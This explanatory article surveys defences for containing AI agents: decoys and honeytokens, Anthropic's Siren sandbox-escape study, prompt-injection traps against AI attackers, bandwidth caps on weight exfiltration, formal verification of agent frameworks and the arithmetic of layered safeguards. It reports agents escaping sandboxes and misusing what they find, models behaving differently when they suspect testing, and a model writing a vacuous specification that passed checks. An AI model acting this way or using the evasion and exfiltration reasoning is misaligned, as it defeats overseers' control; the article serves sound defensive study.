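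An attacker may also be able to pay for a check before it acts. *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) studies a defender who would rather catch intruders than deter them. In the example above, that defender would like the share of decoys to be just under 25%, the highest share that won't deter the intruder. But a check is also most valuable near that share. An intruder who attacks blindly at 25% breaks even, while one who can identify every decoy gains 75 on average, so a check that reveals every decoy is worth buying if it costs less than 75.

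If a check costs 30, the defender has two options. It can raise the share of decoys above 70%, where even an intruder who checks loses money and should go elsewhere. Or it can cut the share to 10%, where the expected loss from decoys is also 30 and checking saves nothing. The intruder then never runs the check, but being able to run it has protected the intruder from most of the decoys. Gans points out that the defender may then see fewer alerts even though the intruder attacks just as many real targets. A drop in alerts is therefore poor evidence that a system has become safer.

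The arithmetic also depends on how much the attacker minds being caught. If *L* is 5 rather than 300, the threshold rises to 95%, and if *L* is zero, no number of decoys will deter the attack. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face put the group's success before their own, so losing one agent may matter very little to such a group. The surviving agents could also learn from the loss which target was the decoy.

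Traps can still catch an attacker that they cannot deter. If a quarter of the targets are decoys, an agent that needs one real target has a 75% chance of reaching it without an alarm, but an agent that needs ten has about a 6% chance. This again depends on the decoys being convincing. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), which generates realistic fake credentials, notes that the chance of catching a thief can collapse if the setting reveals which credential is real.

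### Experiments on people

The largest experiment on people is the Tularosa study by Ferguson-Walter and colleagues. According to *Honeyquest* (2024), 130 professional red teamers, who attack systems to test them, took part in a two-day exercise. The researchers split the participants into four groups, based on whether the network contained decoys and whether the participants had been told about deception.

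*Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that both the decoys and the belief in them affected how much progress the attackers made towards real targets. According to the summary by Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, participants who had merely heard that there might be deception got less far and worked harder, even when they could not reliably pick out the decoys. The warning raised the attackers' estimate of *q*, which takes the defender no effort. But two days is a short time, and attackers who never met a decoy would presumably stop believing the warning.

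A warning may also reduce the number of alarms. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) treats the warned participants as more sceptical and less likely to engage with decoys. It assigns the lowest scepticism to the participants in Moonraker, a follow-up by Shade and colleagues in which 59 computer specialists faced subtler deception inside individual computers. These scores are inputs to the model, not measurements, but they fit the idea that a defender must choose between slowing intruders and catching them.

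Planted records have also caught dishonest insiders. *WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception, describes an experiment in which students played bankers who earned a commission on each loan they approved, and a larger one if they improperly sent the customer to a private lender. When fake applications made up 20% of the list, the researchers detected all of the diverted loans. This is less surprising than it sounds, because someone who diverts ten loans at random has an 89% chance of picking at least one fake, and the researchers had designed the fakes to look lucrative.

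It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI agents. Part of the benefit in the Tularosa study came from attackers wasting effort, which matters less to an attacker that can run hundreds of copies at once and does not get tired.

### Traps aimed at AI attackers

The first traps built for AI attackers exploited the weaknesses of language models. Mantis, the system in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), used prompt injection as a defence by running decoy services whose replies contained instructions for the attacking model. The instructions could disrupt the attack or, in a more aggressive mode, lead the agent to compromise its owner's machine.

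The Mantis paper says that success depends largely on whether attackers can modify their model to avoid such instructions. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), developers increasingly train models to resist them. Training agents to ignore malicious emails will also make them ignore Mantis. *Say Shibboleth* adds that the aggressive mode is not generally usable because it amounts to hacking back.

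*Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, exploits other weaknesses in models, including biases and limited memory, and mostly doesn't use prompt injection. Its defences reportedly protected all eleven machines tested in 2025. But a defence that relies on a model's limited memory will probably weaken as models improve.

Later work has mostly tried new traps rather than repeating these experiments on newer models. The most favourable results come from companies that sell decoys. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports 59 runs of a current AI attack program in Amazon's cloud. Every run touched a decoy, most within five minutes. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) argues that such results occur because decoys exploit what the attacker wants. An attacker that wants access to a company's cloud account will find it hard to pass up a key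 to one.

Ghifiardi, an independent researcher, got a less flattering result. In two early runs, a small model ignored every decoy because it had found a real key that the system leaked. An agent that already has a working route does not need to explore. Ghifiardi then moved the bait to the place where the leak had been and ran 60 sessions with an even smaller model:

| Defence | Sessions in which the agent stole the records | Sessions in which the system cut the agent off |
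|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed and fake key planted | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak accounted for all the measurable prevention, and the fake key added detection. The study used one simple target and weak models, and the agents knew in advance where to look, so the exact rates mean little. The split between prevention and detection is more likely to hold elsewhere, because planting a fake key doesn't close any other route.

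In a separate test, the system refused the attacker's requests within about 0.3 seconds of the attacker logging in to a decoy, while an honest user's requests all went through. An automatic response like this does not depend on someone reading the alarm. It can also be mild, such as a 15-minute suspension, which does less harm if an honest agent is flagged by mistake.

Whether agents recognize decoys depends heavily on what they know. Cordeiro and colleagues found that attacking agents correctly identified 19% of honeypots by default, but 97% when their instructions included published knowledge about honeypots. Tests on unprepared agents can therefore overstate how well a trap works, just as fixed tests made early filters look stronger than they did under adaptive tests.

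However, an agent may recognise a trap and still act on it. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a test that a team at the security company Horizon3.ai gave to AI models, on which people had taken the bait about 37% of the time. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites the team for the finding that agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognised. This looks like a flaw in current agents rather than a strength of the traps, so defenders should not count on it lasting.

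*A Gingerbread House* also proposes a trap that contains an attacker as well as raising an alarm. Once the system has confirmed that a visitor is an attacker, it sends everything that visitor does afterwards, including attacks that would have worked, to an isolated copy of the application. The trap only has to fool the attacker once, but containment then depends entirely on how well the copy is isolated.

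### The Siren study

These experiments used agents whose job was to attack, but Anthropic built a honeypot called Siren to test agents doing ordinary work. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help the agent finish. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. Six Claude models took the test without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Nobody told them they could leave the weakened sandbox, and a second, stronger sandbox kept them off the real internet.

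Anthropic measured how often a model reached outside, how often it used what it found there, and how often no reasonable reading of the task could justify that use. The newest models reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios but made unjustified use of what they found in only 0.6–1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

According to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026), the newest models "fell for the honeypot" 0.6–1.6% of the time. That rate is a reasonable measure of the models' intentions, but the higher figure matters more for containment, because an agent that reaches outside its sandbox has already broken containment, whatever it does next.

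When the researchers described the sandbox to the models and listed its rules, the models reached outside it 68–96% less often. A tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each action before it ran also helped. With all three measures, the models reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by no more than 6 percentage points.

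Most of these agents, then, overstepped limits they would have respected if someone had spelled them out. A hostile agent would have no reason to follow the list. Anthropic says the measures cannot replace properly configuring and repairing the sandbox, and that it does not fully know why the newer models do better (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*). O'Rahilly told Wired that extra training on respecting boundaries could be a driving factor. If the training scenarios resemble Siren's, the improvement may be smaller in situations that differ from them.

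### When a trap stays silent

AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and this can change how they behave. That possibility weakens the evidence from an untriggered trap much more than the evidence from a triggered one.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent would steal credentials if it could. The developer plants a fake credential, and the agent leaves it alone. If a thieving agent would take the bait 90% of the time, the developer can lower its estimate from 20% to about 2%. If a thieving agent would usually suspect the trap and take the bait only 20% of the time, the estimate falls to about 17%.

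More traps help if the agent's chance of spotting each one is independent. Ten of the weaker traps all staying silent would then bring the estimate below 3%. But an agent that has learned to recognise one kind of decoy will probably recognise all ten, so the developer would learn little more from ten than from one. An alarm is still strong evidence in all these cases, as long as honest agents rarely touch the bait.

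Recognizing a trap does not always make an agent behave better. O'Rahilly says other experiments suggest that Claude acts more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real. Anthropic found something similar when it put two newer models through a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. The models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 had, and only after stating a view about what kind of environment they were in. An obvious trap makes an agent look more dangerous than it is if the agent is reckless because it thinks nothing is real, and less dangerous if it behaves well only while it suspects someone is watching. The results for Claude fit the first case, but they cannot establish how a future model with different motives would behave.

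Defenders can't tell how reassuring a month without a triggered trap should be unless they measure how often the traps catch agents that are trying to steal, including agents that know traps are in use.

Suspicion can also help the defender outside tests. An agent that cannot tell real credentials from fake ones, and that wants to avoid being caught, has a reason to leave both alone. If it does, nothing is stolen and no alarms go off. But the defender would also see no alarms if the agent had learned to avoid only the fake ones, so the defender cannot tell the two cases apart from the alarms alone.

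### Traps that go off when an agent reads them

Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) describes a trap that does not need to fool the agent. The defender plants random strings outside the sandbox. If the agent reads one, the program that runs the agent includes it in the next request to the language model, and a simple check blocks that request before it reaches the model. This happens even if the agent never tries to use the string.

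Here, inspecting a decoy raises an alarm, whereas Gans's model assumes that the intruder can inspect one without doing so. The block also comes before the AI model can consider whether the string is a trap. The check is very narrow, since it only compares text with a list.

Anthropic tested planted strings on recordings of 1,753 Siren sessions, in 1,294 of which the agent had escaped. The strings would have blocked a request in 1,209 of the escapes, or 93% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes*). In 11 of those 1,209 sessions, the model had already seen the secret before the request would have been blocked.

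A replay cannot show how agents would react to being blocked, because their actions are already recorded. Anthropic warns that an agent whose helper agents keep failing may look for a way around the check. The defence also works only where the defender controls the connection between the agent and its model, so it would not stop an agent running a copy of its model elsewhere. Anyone who learns one of the strings could also use it to block the organisation's own agents until somebody replaced it.

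The researchers had built the weaknesses into these sandboxes, so they presumably knew roughly where an agent would come out. Even so, in 85 of the escapes the agent never read a planted string. Defenders who don't know where their sandbox is weak would have to guess where to put the strings.

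## When does a defence hold however clever the attacker is?

Some defences rely on limits that apply to any agent, however intelligent. For example, no agent can work out a password from a file that contains no information about it, however long it thinks. By contrast, a trap stops working once an agent learns to avoid it, and a sandbox stops working once an agent finds a flaw in it.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

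Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in a report for the US research organisation RAND, want to base safeguards against superintelligence on limits of this kind. These are limits on how much anyone can compute, what they can infer from the information they have, and what they can do to the physical world. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present the idea as a hypothesis and do not expect any defence to be perfect.

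In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. AIvan becomes more capable at each stage, and Alice and Bob respond. When AIvan can find keys stored on a computer, they move the keys offline. They add a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and then switch to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. By the end AIvan can invent new physics, and Alice and Bob resort to a one-time pad, a random key that they use only once. Each change also makes AIvan use more time, energy or computing power and makes it more likely that somebody notices the attack.

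A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that protecting a message is very different from protecting a society. A hostile AI might poison a water supply, sabotage a nuclear power plant or turn self-driving cars into weapons, and protecting all such targets could take years that people may not have. The commenter adds that human attackers have already beaten several of the proposed safeguards. For instance, the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection.

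Stuxnet probably crossed the air gap on a USB stick that somebody carried in. It is evidence against air gaps as people run them, which is what matters to a defender, but it doesn't weaken the argument from physical limits. The objection about scale is harder to answer. A sandbox has one boundary, which its owner can keep small, while a country has millions of boundaries with different owners. The RAND argument is therefore more convincing for containing an agent in one place than for protecting everything it might attack. But, as the reply acknowledges, defences around the targets would also work against an AI that another developer had released or a criminal was using.

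### What the one-time pad guarantees

Suppose Alice wants to send the word STAY and the key is QBXM. She numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, going back to A after Z. The result is IUXK. Bob subtracts the key and gets STAY.

AIvan sees only IUXK. If the key had been DJTG, the message would have been FLEE. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible four-letter messages, and for each of them exactly one key produces IUXK. Since Alice picked the key at random, every message *m* had the same chance of producing the ciphertext *c* that AIvan sees:

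P(*c* | *m*) = 1/26⁴ for every *m*, so by Bayes' theorem P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*).

AIvan knows no more about the content after seeing the ciphertext than before. With unlimited computing power, it could list all 456,976 messages, but that would give it no reason to prefer one of them. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the general proof in 1949.

Information-theoretic secrecy needs no assumption about the attacker's ability, but the key must be random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. During the Second World War, a Soviet supplier broke the last condition by printing some pages of key twice, which eventually let American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages.

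Shannon also proved that no system with perfect secrecy can use a key shorter than the message. To protect a terabyte of data, Alice has to give Bob a terabyte of key in advance. The pad doesn't hide when she writes or how much, and it doesn't prevent tampering. Someone who correctly guesses that the message is STAY can change the ciphertext so that Bob reads FLEE, without knowing the key. A separate authentication code can make such tampering extremely unlikely to succeed, whatever the attacker's computing power, but it uses more key.

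Encryption only protects data from those who lack the key, which is its main limitation for containment. It can keep an agent from reading other customers' records on a shared disk, but it doesn't restrain an agent that needs to read the data to do its job.

### A cap on bandwidth

Information theory also limits how fast an agent can send out data it already has. If a link carries at most 1,000 bits a second, no encoding can make it carry more, however clever the agent is. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. An agent with a terabyte of them, or 8 × 10¹² bits, would need 8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 250 years, to copy itself to another computer over that link.

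A one-kilobyte message, however, takes eight seconds to send and can hold several passwords or a short letter asking somebody outside for help. To make a kilobyte take a day, the defender would have to lower the cap to about 0.09 bits a second, and an ordinary 100-word answer would then take around 14 hours.

The cap also has to apply to total traffic. At 1,000 bits a second, a model can write about 20 words a second, which is faster than people read, so a user would hardly notice the limit. But a million users at that rate receive a billion bits a second, enough to carry a terabyte in a little over two hours. If the model could hide data in only 1% of its output, the same theft would take about nine days, though somebody outside would have to collect the pieces. A smaller model, of 10 gigabytes, could be copied out through a single link capped at 1,000 bits a second in two and a half years,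 which is slow but conceivable.

### Encryption that rests on unproved assumptions

Almost nobody uses one-time pads, because sharing such long keys is impractical. Ordinary encryption protects any amount of data with a short key, often 256 bits, so an attacker can in principle try every key until the message makes sense.

Physics rules out trying all 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) keys. A conventional computer that erased a single bit for each key it tried, using the least energy that physics allows at the temperature of deep space, would need the Sun's entire output for more than 10²⁰ years. A quantum computer would need about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still far out of reach. An attacker might still find a shortcut, and nobody has proved that none exists.

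The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) why public-key cryptography is more exposed to shortcuts for breaking it than symmetric ciphers are. Symmetric ciphers, in which both sides hold the same key, scramble data in a deliberately messy way that is hard to untangle. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely and lets a computer check who signed a message, needs a problem that is easy in one direction but hard to reverse without a secret. People have found only a handful of suitable problems. All of them have a neat mathematical structure, and too few experts have studied them to be sure that the structure allows no shortcut.

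AI models began to test this in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review in a US government competition. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, working with a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the work of recovering a secret key from more than 2⁶⁰ operations to about 2³⁸, a factor of millions. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the lost security, but it would also remove much of the reason to use HAWK, which was its efficiency. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, and the attack does not carry over to other schemes.

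The same model improved an attack on AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds. The attack works on a version with seven and does not affect the full cipher. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but the attacker must first get the defender to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen texts, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion texts a second. The two results fit Green's distinction between structured and messy designs, though they are only two cases.

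### The hypotheses that fell in October

In October, AI models refuted several assumptions about which problems are hard. One was that deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, a problem called 3SUM, requires about *n*² steps. Another was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* points on a map requires about *n*³ steps. Many computer scientists had accepted both assumptions after decades of failed attempts to lower either exponent, and had used them to argue that hundreds of other problems were hard too.

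Claude found an algorithm that lowers both exponents. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplified and strengthened it, bringing them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. There is no practical gain, because even for a list of a billion numbers, *n*¹·⁹⁹⁹² is less than 2% smaller than *n*², and the algorithm's enormous fixed overhead outweighs the difference. Ordinary encryption does not rely on either hypothesis, although a few experimental schemes do.

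The refutation matters more as evidence about how far to trust such assumptions. Cryptographers believe that a problem is hard mainly because capable people have tried to solve it and failed. Here they had tried for decades, yet the new algorithm adapted techniques published in 1981 and 1982. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success. The attack on HAWK also combined known tools. So people had failed for so long partly because they had not searched thoroughly enough.

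Many of the refuted hypotheses failed at the same time because computer scientists had proved connections between the problems, so one new idea could refute the whole group. People usually find such connections reassuring, since a problem seems harder if solving it would also solve other famous problems.

Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) soon gave a different, simpler 3SUM algorithm in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, which takes about five pages to explain. It also refuted a related hypothesis, about sums of five or any larger odd number of terms, which the October paper had left open.

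In the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic separately disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* yes-or-no switches to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with *n*. It actually grows slightly more slowly. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that a weaker hypothesis from 1990 remains plausible and can replace the old one in many arguments. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) describes the new algorithms as unlikely to be practical.

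### The November attack on lattices

The main post-quantum standards rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The lattices in these problems have extra structure that makes encryption faster. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that exploits this structure. This is the result closest to systems in use, as one of the standards, ML-KEM, already protects connections in Chrome and Safari and messages in Signal and iMessage (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

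The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a body of leading cryptographers, explains in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack needs far more computation than older attacks that were already impractical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the standards.

The attack matters because the computation it needs to break structured lattices grows more slowly than cryptographers had expected. They had expected exponential growth with a size parameter *n*, but the computation grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. Ignoring constants, if *n* is a million, 2ⁿ has about 300,000 digits, while *n* to the power log₂ *n* has about 120. The current standards keep *n* at 256 and gain security in another way, so this difference doesn't directly affect them. CIRG expects the attack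 to improve soon but does not know whether the improvements will reach the standards.

Anthropic found no improved attack on lattices without the extra structure, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind them. In July, too, the scheme with exploitable structure was weakened most.

Ryan advises organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a hurried change is more likely to expose their data than the attack is. For new systems, CIRG recommends the highest security level that is practical, designs that let engineers replace a broken scheme quickly, and hybrids that combine two schemes based on different mathematics. An attacker has to break both schemes to read a message protected by a well-built hybrid.

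Alice and Bob's switch to post-quantum encryption therefore still works, but it gives less assurance against a superintelligence than it seemed to when RAND published the example. The 2026 results are known because the companies published them, and Anthropic gave several cryptographers two weeks' notice of the lattice attack. An agent that found a practical shortcut while trying to escape would have no reason to tell anybody. It therefore seems at least as useful for AI companies to report which systems resisted attack, and how much effort they spent on each, as to report their successes. CIRG has asked them to report both.

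### Programs with machine-checked proofs

Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification, which can rule out all flaws of a certain kind. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, too many to test, but one proof can cover them all.

The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel that researchers in Australia verified in 2009. Although seL4 has under 10,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in Linux, verifying it took about 20 person-years. The proof rules out whole classes of flaw, including the memory errors that attackers often use to take over other kernels, but it assumes that the hardware works correctly.

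The US defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 against attackers in HACMS, a programme that ran from 2012 to 2017. Engineers rebuilt part of the software of Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, and used seL4 to keep its components apart. In 2015, professional hackers had six weeks with the helicopter's computers and started with control of one component, but they could not reach the flight controls. Much of the helicopter's software was unverified, so the test suggests that a small verified core can confine larger unverified programs. Six weeks of human effort is a modest test by the standards of 2026, but the proof does not depend on how long the attackers try.

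Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, apply the idea to AI agents. They verify the agent's framework, the ordinary program that turns the AI's decisions into actions such as opening a file. They assume nothing about the AI itself, which in their model can choose any available action at any moment. The proof has four parts:

1. They write a simplified model of the framework and a policy that every step must obey. The policy can refer to the state before the step, the action that the AI requested, the effect on the outside world and the state afterwards.
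2. They prove that the simplified model obeys the policy for every possible sequence of requests.
3. They prove that the framework starts in a state that matches the model's, and that every step the framework can take matches a step of the model in response to the same request.
4. They prove that if a step of the model obeys the policy, so does the matching step of the framework.

The framework therefore matches the model at the start and after every step, and it always complies with the policy. Part 2 covers every sequence of requests, including any that a superintelligence would choose. The proof that perfect containment is impossible does not apply, because this framework is allowed to refuse harmless requests and its designers have to verify only one program.

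Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, a very small framework, with four kinds of action. Its policy lets the agent read files only in its own workspace, use only approved tools and take a limited number of steps. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, and the checking software confirmed each part in under three seconds. The method has so far worked on two example agents, but if it works for larger frameworks, verification may no longer need decades of expert labour.

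The guarantee assumes effect exclusivity, meaning that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified framework. An agent that can run its own code might get around the framework through a flaw in the programming language or the operating system, so Moon and Varshney recommend putting a sandbox underneath. The proof is also nearly worthless if the permitted actions include running arbitrary commands. A framework that permits only a short list of specific actions has a strong guarantee because the agent can do little.

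A framework can also be proved correct and still enforce the wrong policy. Suppose OpenAI had verified a framework that let agents contact only its internal package library. In July 2026, agents could still have sent each other messages through that library without breaking the rule. Like Airlock's guard, a verified framework checks where a request goes but cannot check whether an approved service is safe.

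Mistakes in a specification can be hard to see. In one of the PocketFlow experiments, the standard template for safety rules had no field for the sensitive actions of the agent under study. The AI model that wrote the specification could see the framework's code, and it left the closest field empty. The rule about that field was then true because it applied to nothing. The proof passed all the automatic checks, although no rule covered the sensitive actions. When the researchers hid the code, the model used the field to stand for the sensitive actions, so the rule applied to them.

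### Ways around a sound guarantee

All of these guarantees apply to a mathematical description of a system, and an attacker faces the system itself.

A proof offers no protection against side channels it leaves out. Shannon's proof covers only the ciphertext, so it doesn't help if a camera can see Alice's screen. Programs have leaked the keys of sound ciphers because some keys took slightly longer to process than others. Later proofs about seL4 show that it stops programs from passing information through its memory, but they don't cover timing. Moon and Varshney also exclude side channels and timing. A bandwidth cap holds only if the defender has found every path, including any through a forgotten wireless chip.

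Hardware can break the assumptions too. In some memory chips, ordinary software can flip bits in places it has no permission to write to. In 2018, researchers revealed that many processors let programs read memory that the kernel was supposed to protect. The proofs about software remained valid, but one of their assumptions was false on those processors. Defenders can add hardware faults to the description once they know about them, so the remaining risk is that an agent finds a fault first.

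Mathematical guarantees don't cover the people who hold the keys. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat these people as a kind of side channel and argue that trying to persuade them might not work and may expose the AI. They suggest requiring several people to approve an action, or splitting a secret between them. A one-time pad can split a release code by giving one person a random key and another the code encrypted with that key. An AI that persuades only one of them learns nothing about the code.

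If an AI has a 20% chance of persuading any one person and needs to persuade three, it succeeds 0.8% of the time. Otherwise, at least one person has refused and can raise the alarm. The reply on the Effective Altruism Forum describes this as the stronger part of the RAND report but questions whether the chance can be made so small. The calculation treats the three people as independent, but colleagues who trust each other and have read the same persuasive report may all say yes for the same reason.

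An attacker may be able to get people's approval by changing what they see, without having to persuade them. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that required several people to sign large transfers. The signers believed they were approving a routine transfer, because the thieves had tampered with the software that displayed it. The signatures were genuine and the cryptography worked as designed. More signers would have helped only if at least one of them had checked the transfer on equipment the thieves did not control.

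## Do several imperfect defences add up to a strong one?

Requiring several signatures on a transfer is a form of defence in depth, which combines several defences so that no single failure is enough for a breach. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rely on it in their safety plans. Defence in depth can turn weak defences into a strong one, but only if they fail for different reasons and the attacker cannot beat them one at a time.

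### Multiplying the layers

Suppose an agent has to get past a filter, a sandbox and a block on network traffic, and each layer stops nine attempts in ten. If the layers fail independently, the chance that an attempt gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten independent safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, so the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. The paper favours defence in depth because no single technique is reliable enough.

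An attacker may try more than once, however. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one breach in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p*, the chance that an attempt gets past every layer, is one in a thousand, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, the same as against a single filter that stops 999 in 1,000. To keep that chance below 1%, the defender has to stop the attacker after ten attempts. A fourth layer as good as the others would raise that limit to 100.

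### An attacker that keeps its progress

These figures assume every attempt starts afresh. Now suppose the attacker can see which layer stopped it, and a method that worked once keeps working. The attacker needs about ten attempts to get past the first layer, then reuses the method that worked while it looks for a way past the second, and so on. The table shows how much this changes the average number of attempts.

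| Layers, each stopping 90% of attempts | Attempts needed if each starts afresh | Attempts needed if the attacker keeps its progress (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 100 |

An extra layer of defence multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs if it must start over after each failure, but adds only about ten if it keeps its progress. Within 60 attempts, an attacker that keeps its progress has about a 95% chance of getting past three layers, compared with 6% for one that starts over.

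Attackers have had some success against real layers of filters. In *STACK*, a study led by FAR.AI, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report that standard attacks on layered filters never succeeded, but an attack designed for them succeeded on 71% of dangerous requests. The success rate was 33% when they prepared the attack against a different set of filters.

Real layers can also work better together than the table suggests, because a method that beats one may make another harder to beat. For example, an agent that leaks data slowly enough to stay under a bandwidth cap gives a monitor more time to notice the leak.

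Many agents that share what they learn have the same advantage as one agent that keeps its progress. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board in OpenAI's tests, so a limit of three attempts per agent would have allowed about 3,600 attempts in total. Deleting an agent after its third attempt does not delete the notes it has left for the others.

### Layers with a common cause of failure

The multiplication also goes wrong if one event can disable several layers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the attacker gets hold of an administrator account that can switch off all three layers. The chance of a breach on a single attempt is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, which is 11 times the 0.1% for the layers alone. Adding more layers cannot bring the chance below 1% if the same account can switch them off too.

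Defences can also fail together when they share software or training data. Two sandboxes that rely on the same kernel may both fail because of one flaw in it, and two filters trained on the same examples may both miss an attack that those examples leave out.

A single decision can also remove more than one layer of defence. Developers who think a run is only a test may switch off a model's safeguards and isolate it less carefully. Both protections were missing in all four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz lists another case the company disclosed, in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions.

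Failures can also spread from one agent to another. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts and recommend checking for such cascades before deployment. This matters for defence in depth because developers increasingly use AI agents to check one another's work.

Most shared causes are less tidy than a stolen account, and statisticians summarise their effect as a correlation, *ρ*. If two layers miss attacks with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both miss the same attack is

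*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

When *ρ* is zero, this is the product of the two miss rates. If each layer misses 10% and *ρ* is 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second layer nearly halves the number of misses, but an independent one would have cut it tenfold.

### Do AI safeguards fail together?

Software engineers learned in the 1980s not to assume that separately written programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 separately written versions of the same program and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes two recent experiments with AI-written programs, which had the same problem. In one, which covered 12 models, a majority vote among five programs achieved less than half the improvement it would have if their errors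 had been independent.

The paper also cites evidence that models make more similar errors as they become more capable. If so, a developer who upgrades several AI monitors may improve each one but gain less from combining them.

The clearest measurements for agents come from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested defences that check an agent's actions before they run. One defence was a list of 174 fixed rules, and the others were AI models acting as judges. The test included 1,119 actions, 560 of which a defence should block.

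Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these. If their errors had been independent, the two together would have missed 1.1%, but they missed 5.2%. The fixed rules alone missed 13.4%, slightly more than either judge, yet the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, about what independent errors would give.

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The two judges together count as about 1.3 layers (ln 0.052 / ln 0.105). The rules and the judge together count as about 2.1, which is within the margin of error of two full layers.

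A layer's score when tested alone was therefore a poor guide to its value in the stack. When Yang added rules about cloud services, the rule list by itself missed 20% fewer actions, but the new rules stopped none of the actions that had been getting past any group of three judges.

The study didn't test an attacker who adapted to the defences. Someone who knows the fixed rules can look for a dangerous action that none of them covers, leaving only the judge to stop it. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection from areas they weren't written for. The results support combining different kinds of defence, but they don't show that both layers would be effective against a capable agent.

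Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use adaptive attacks, on a stack of seven safeguards around a small language model from 2023. The safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful requests. However, two runs of the attack with no safeguards in place also tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation. Some requests are easier to get answered, with or without safeguards. Yang likewise attributes 32% to 62% of the correlation between judges to some actions being harder to recognise, depending on how difficulty is measured.

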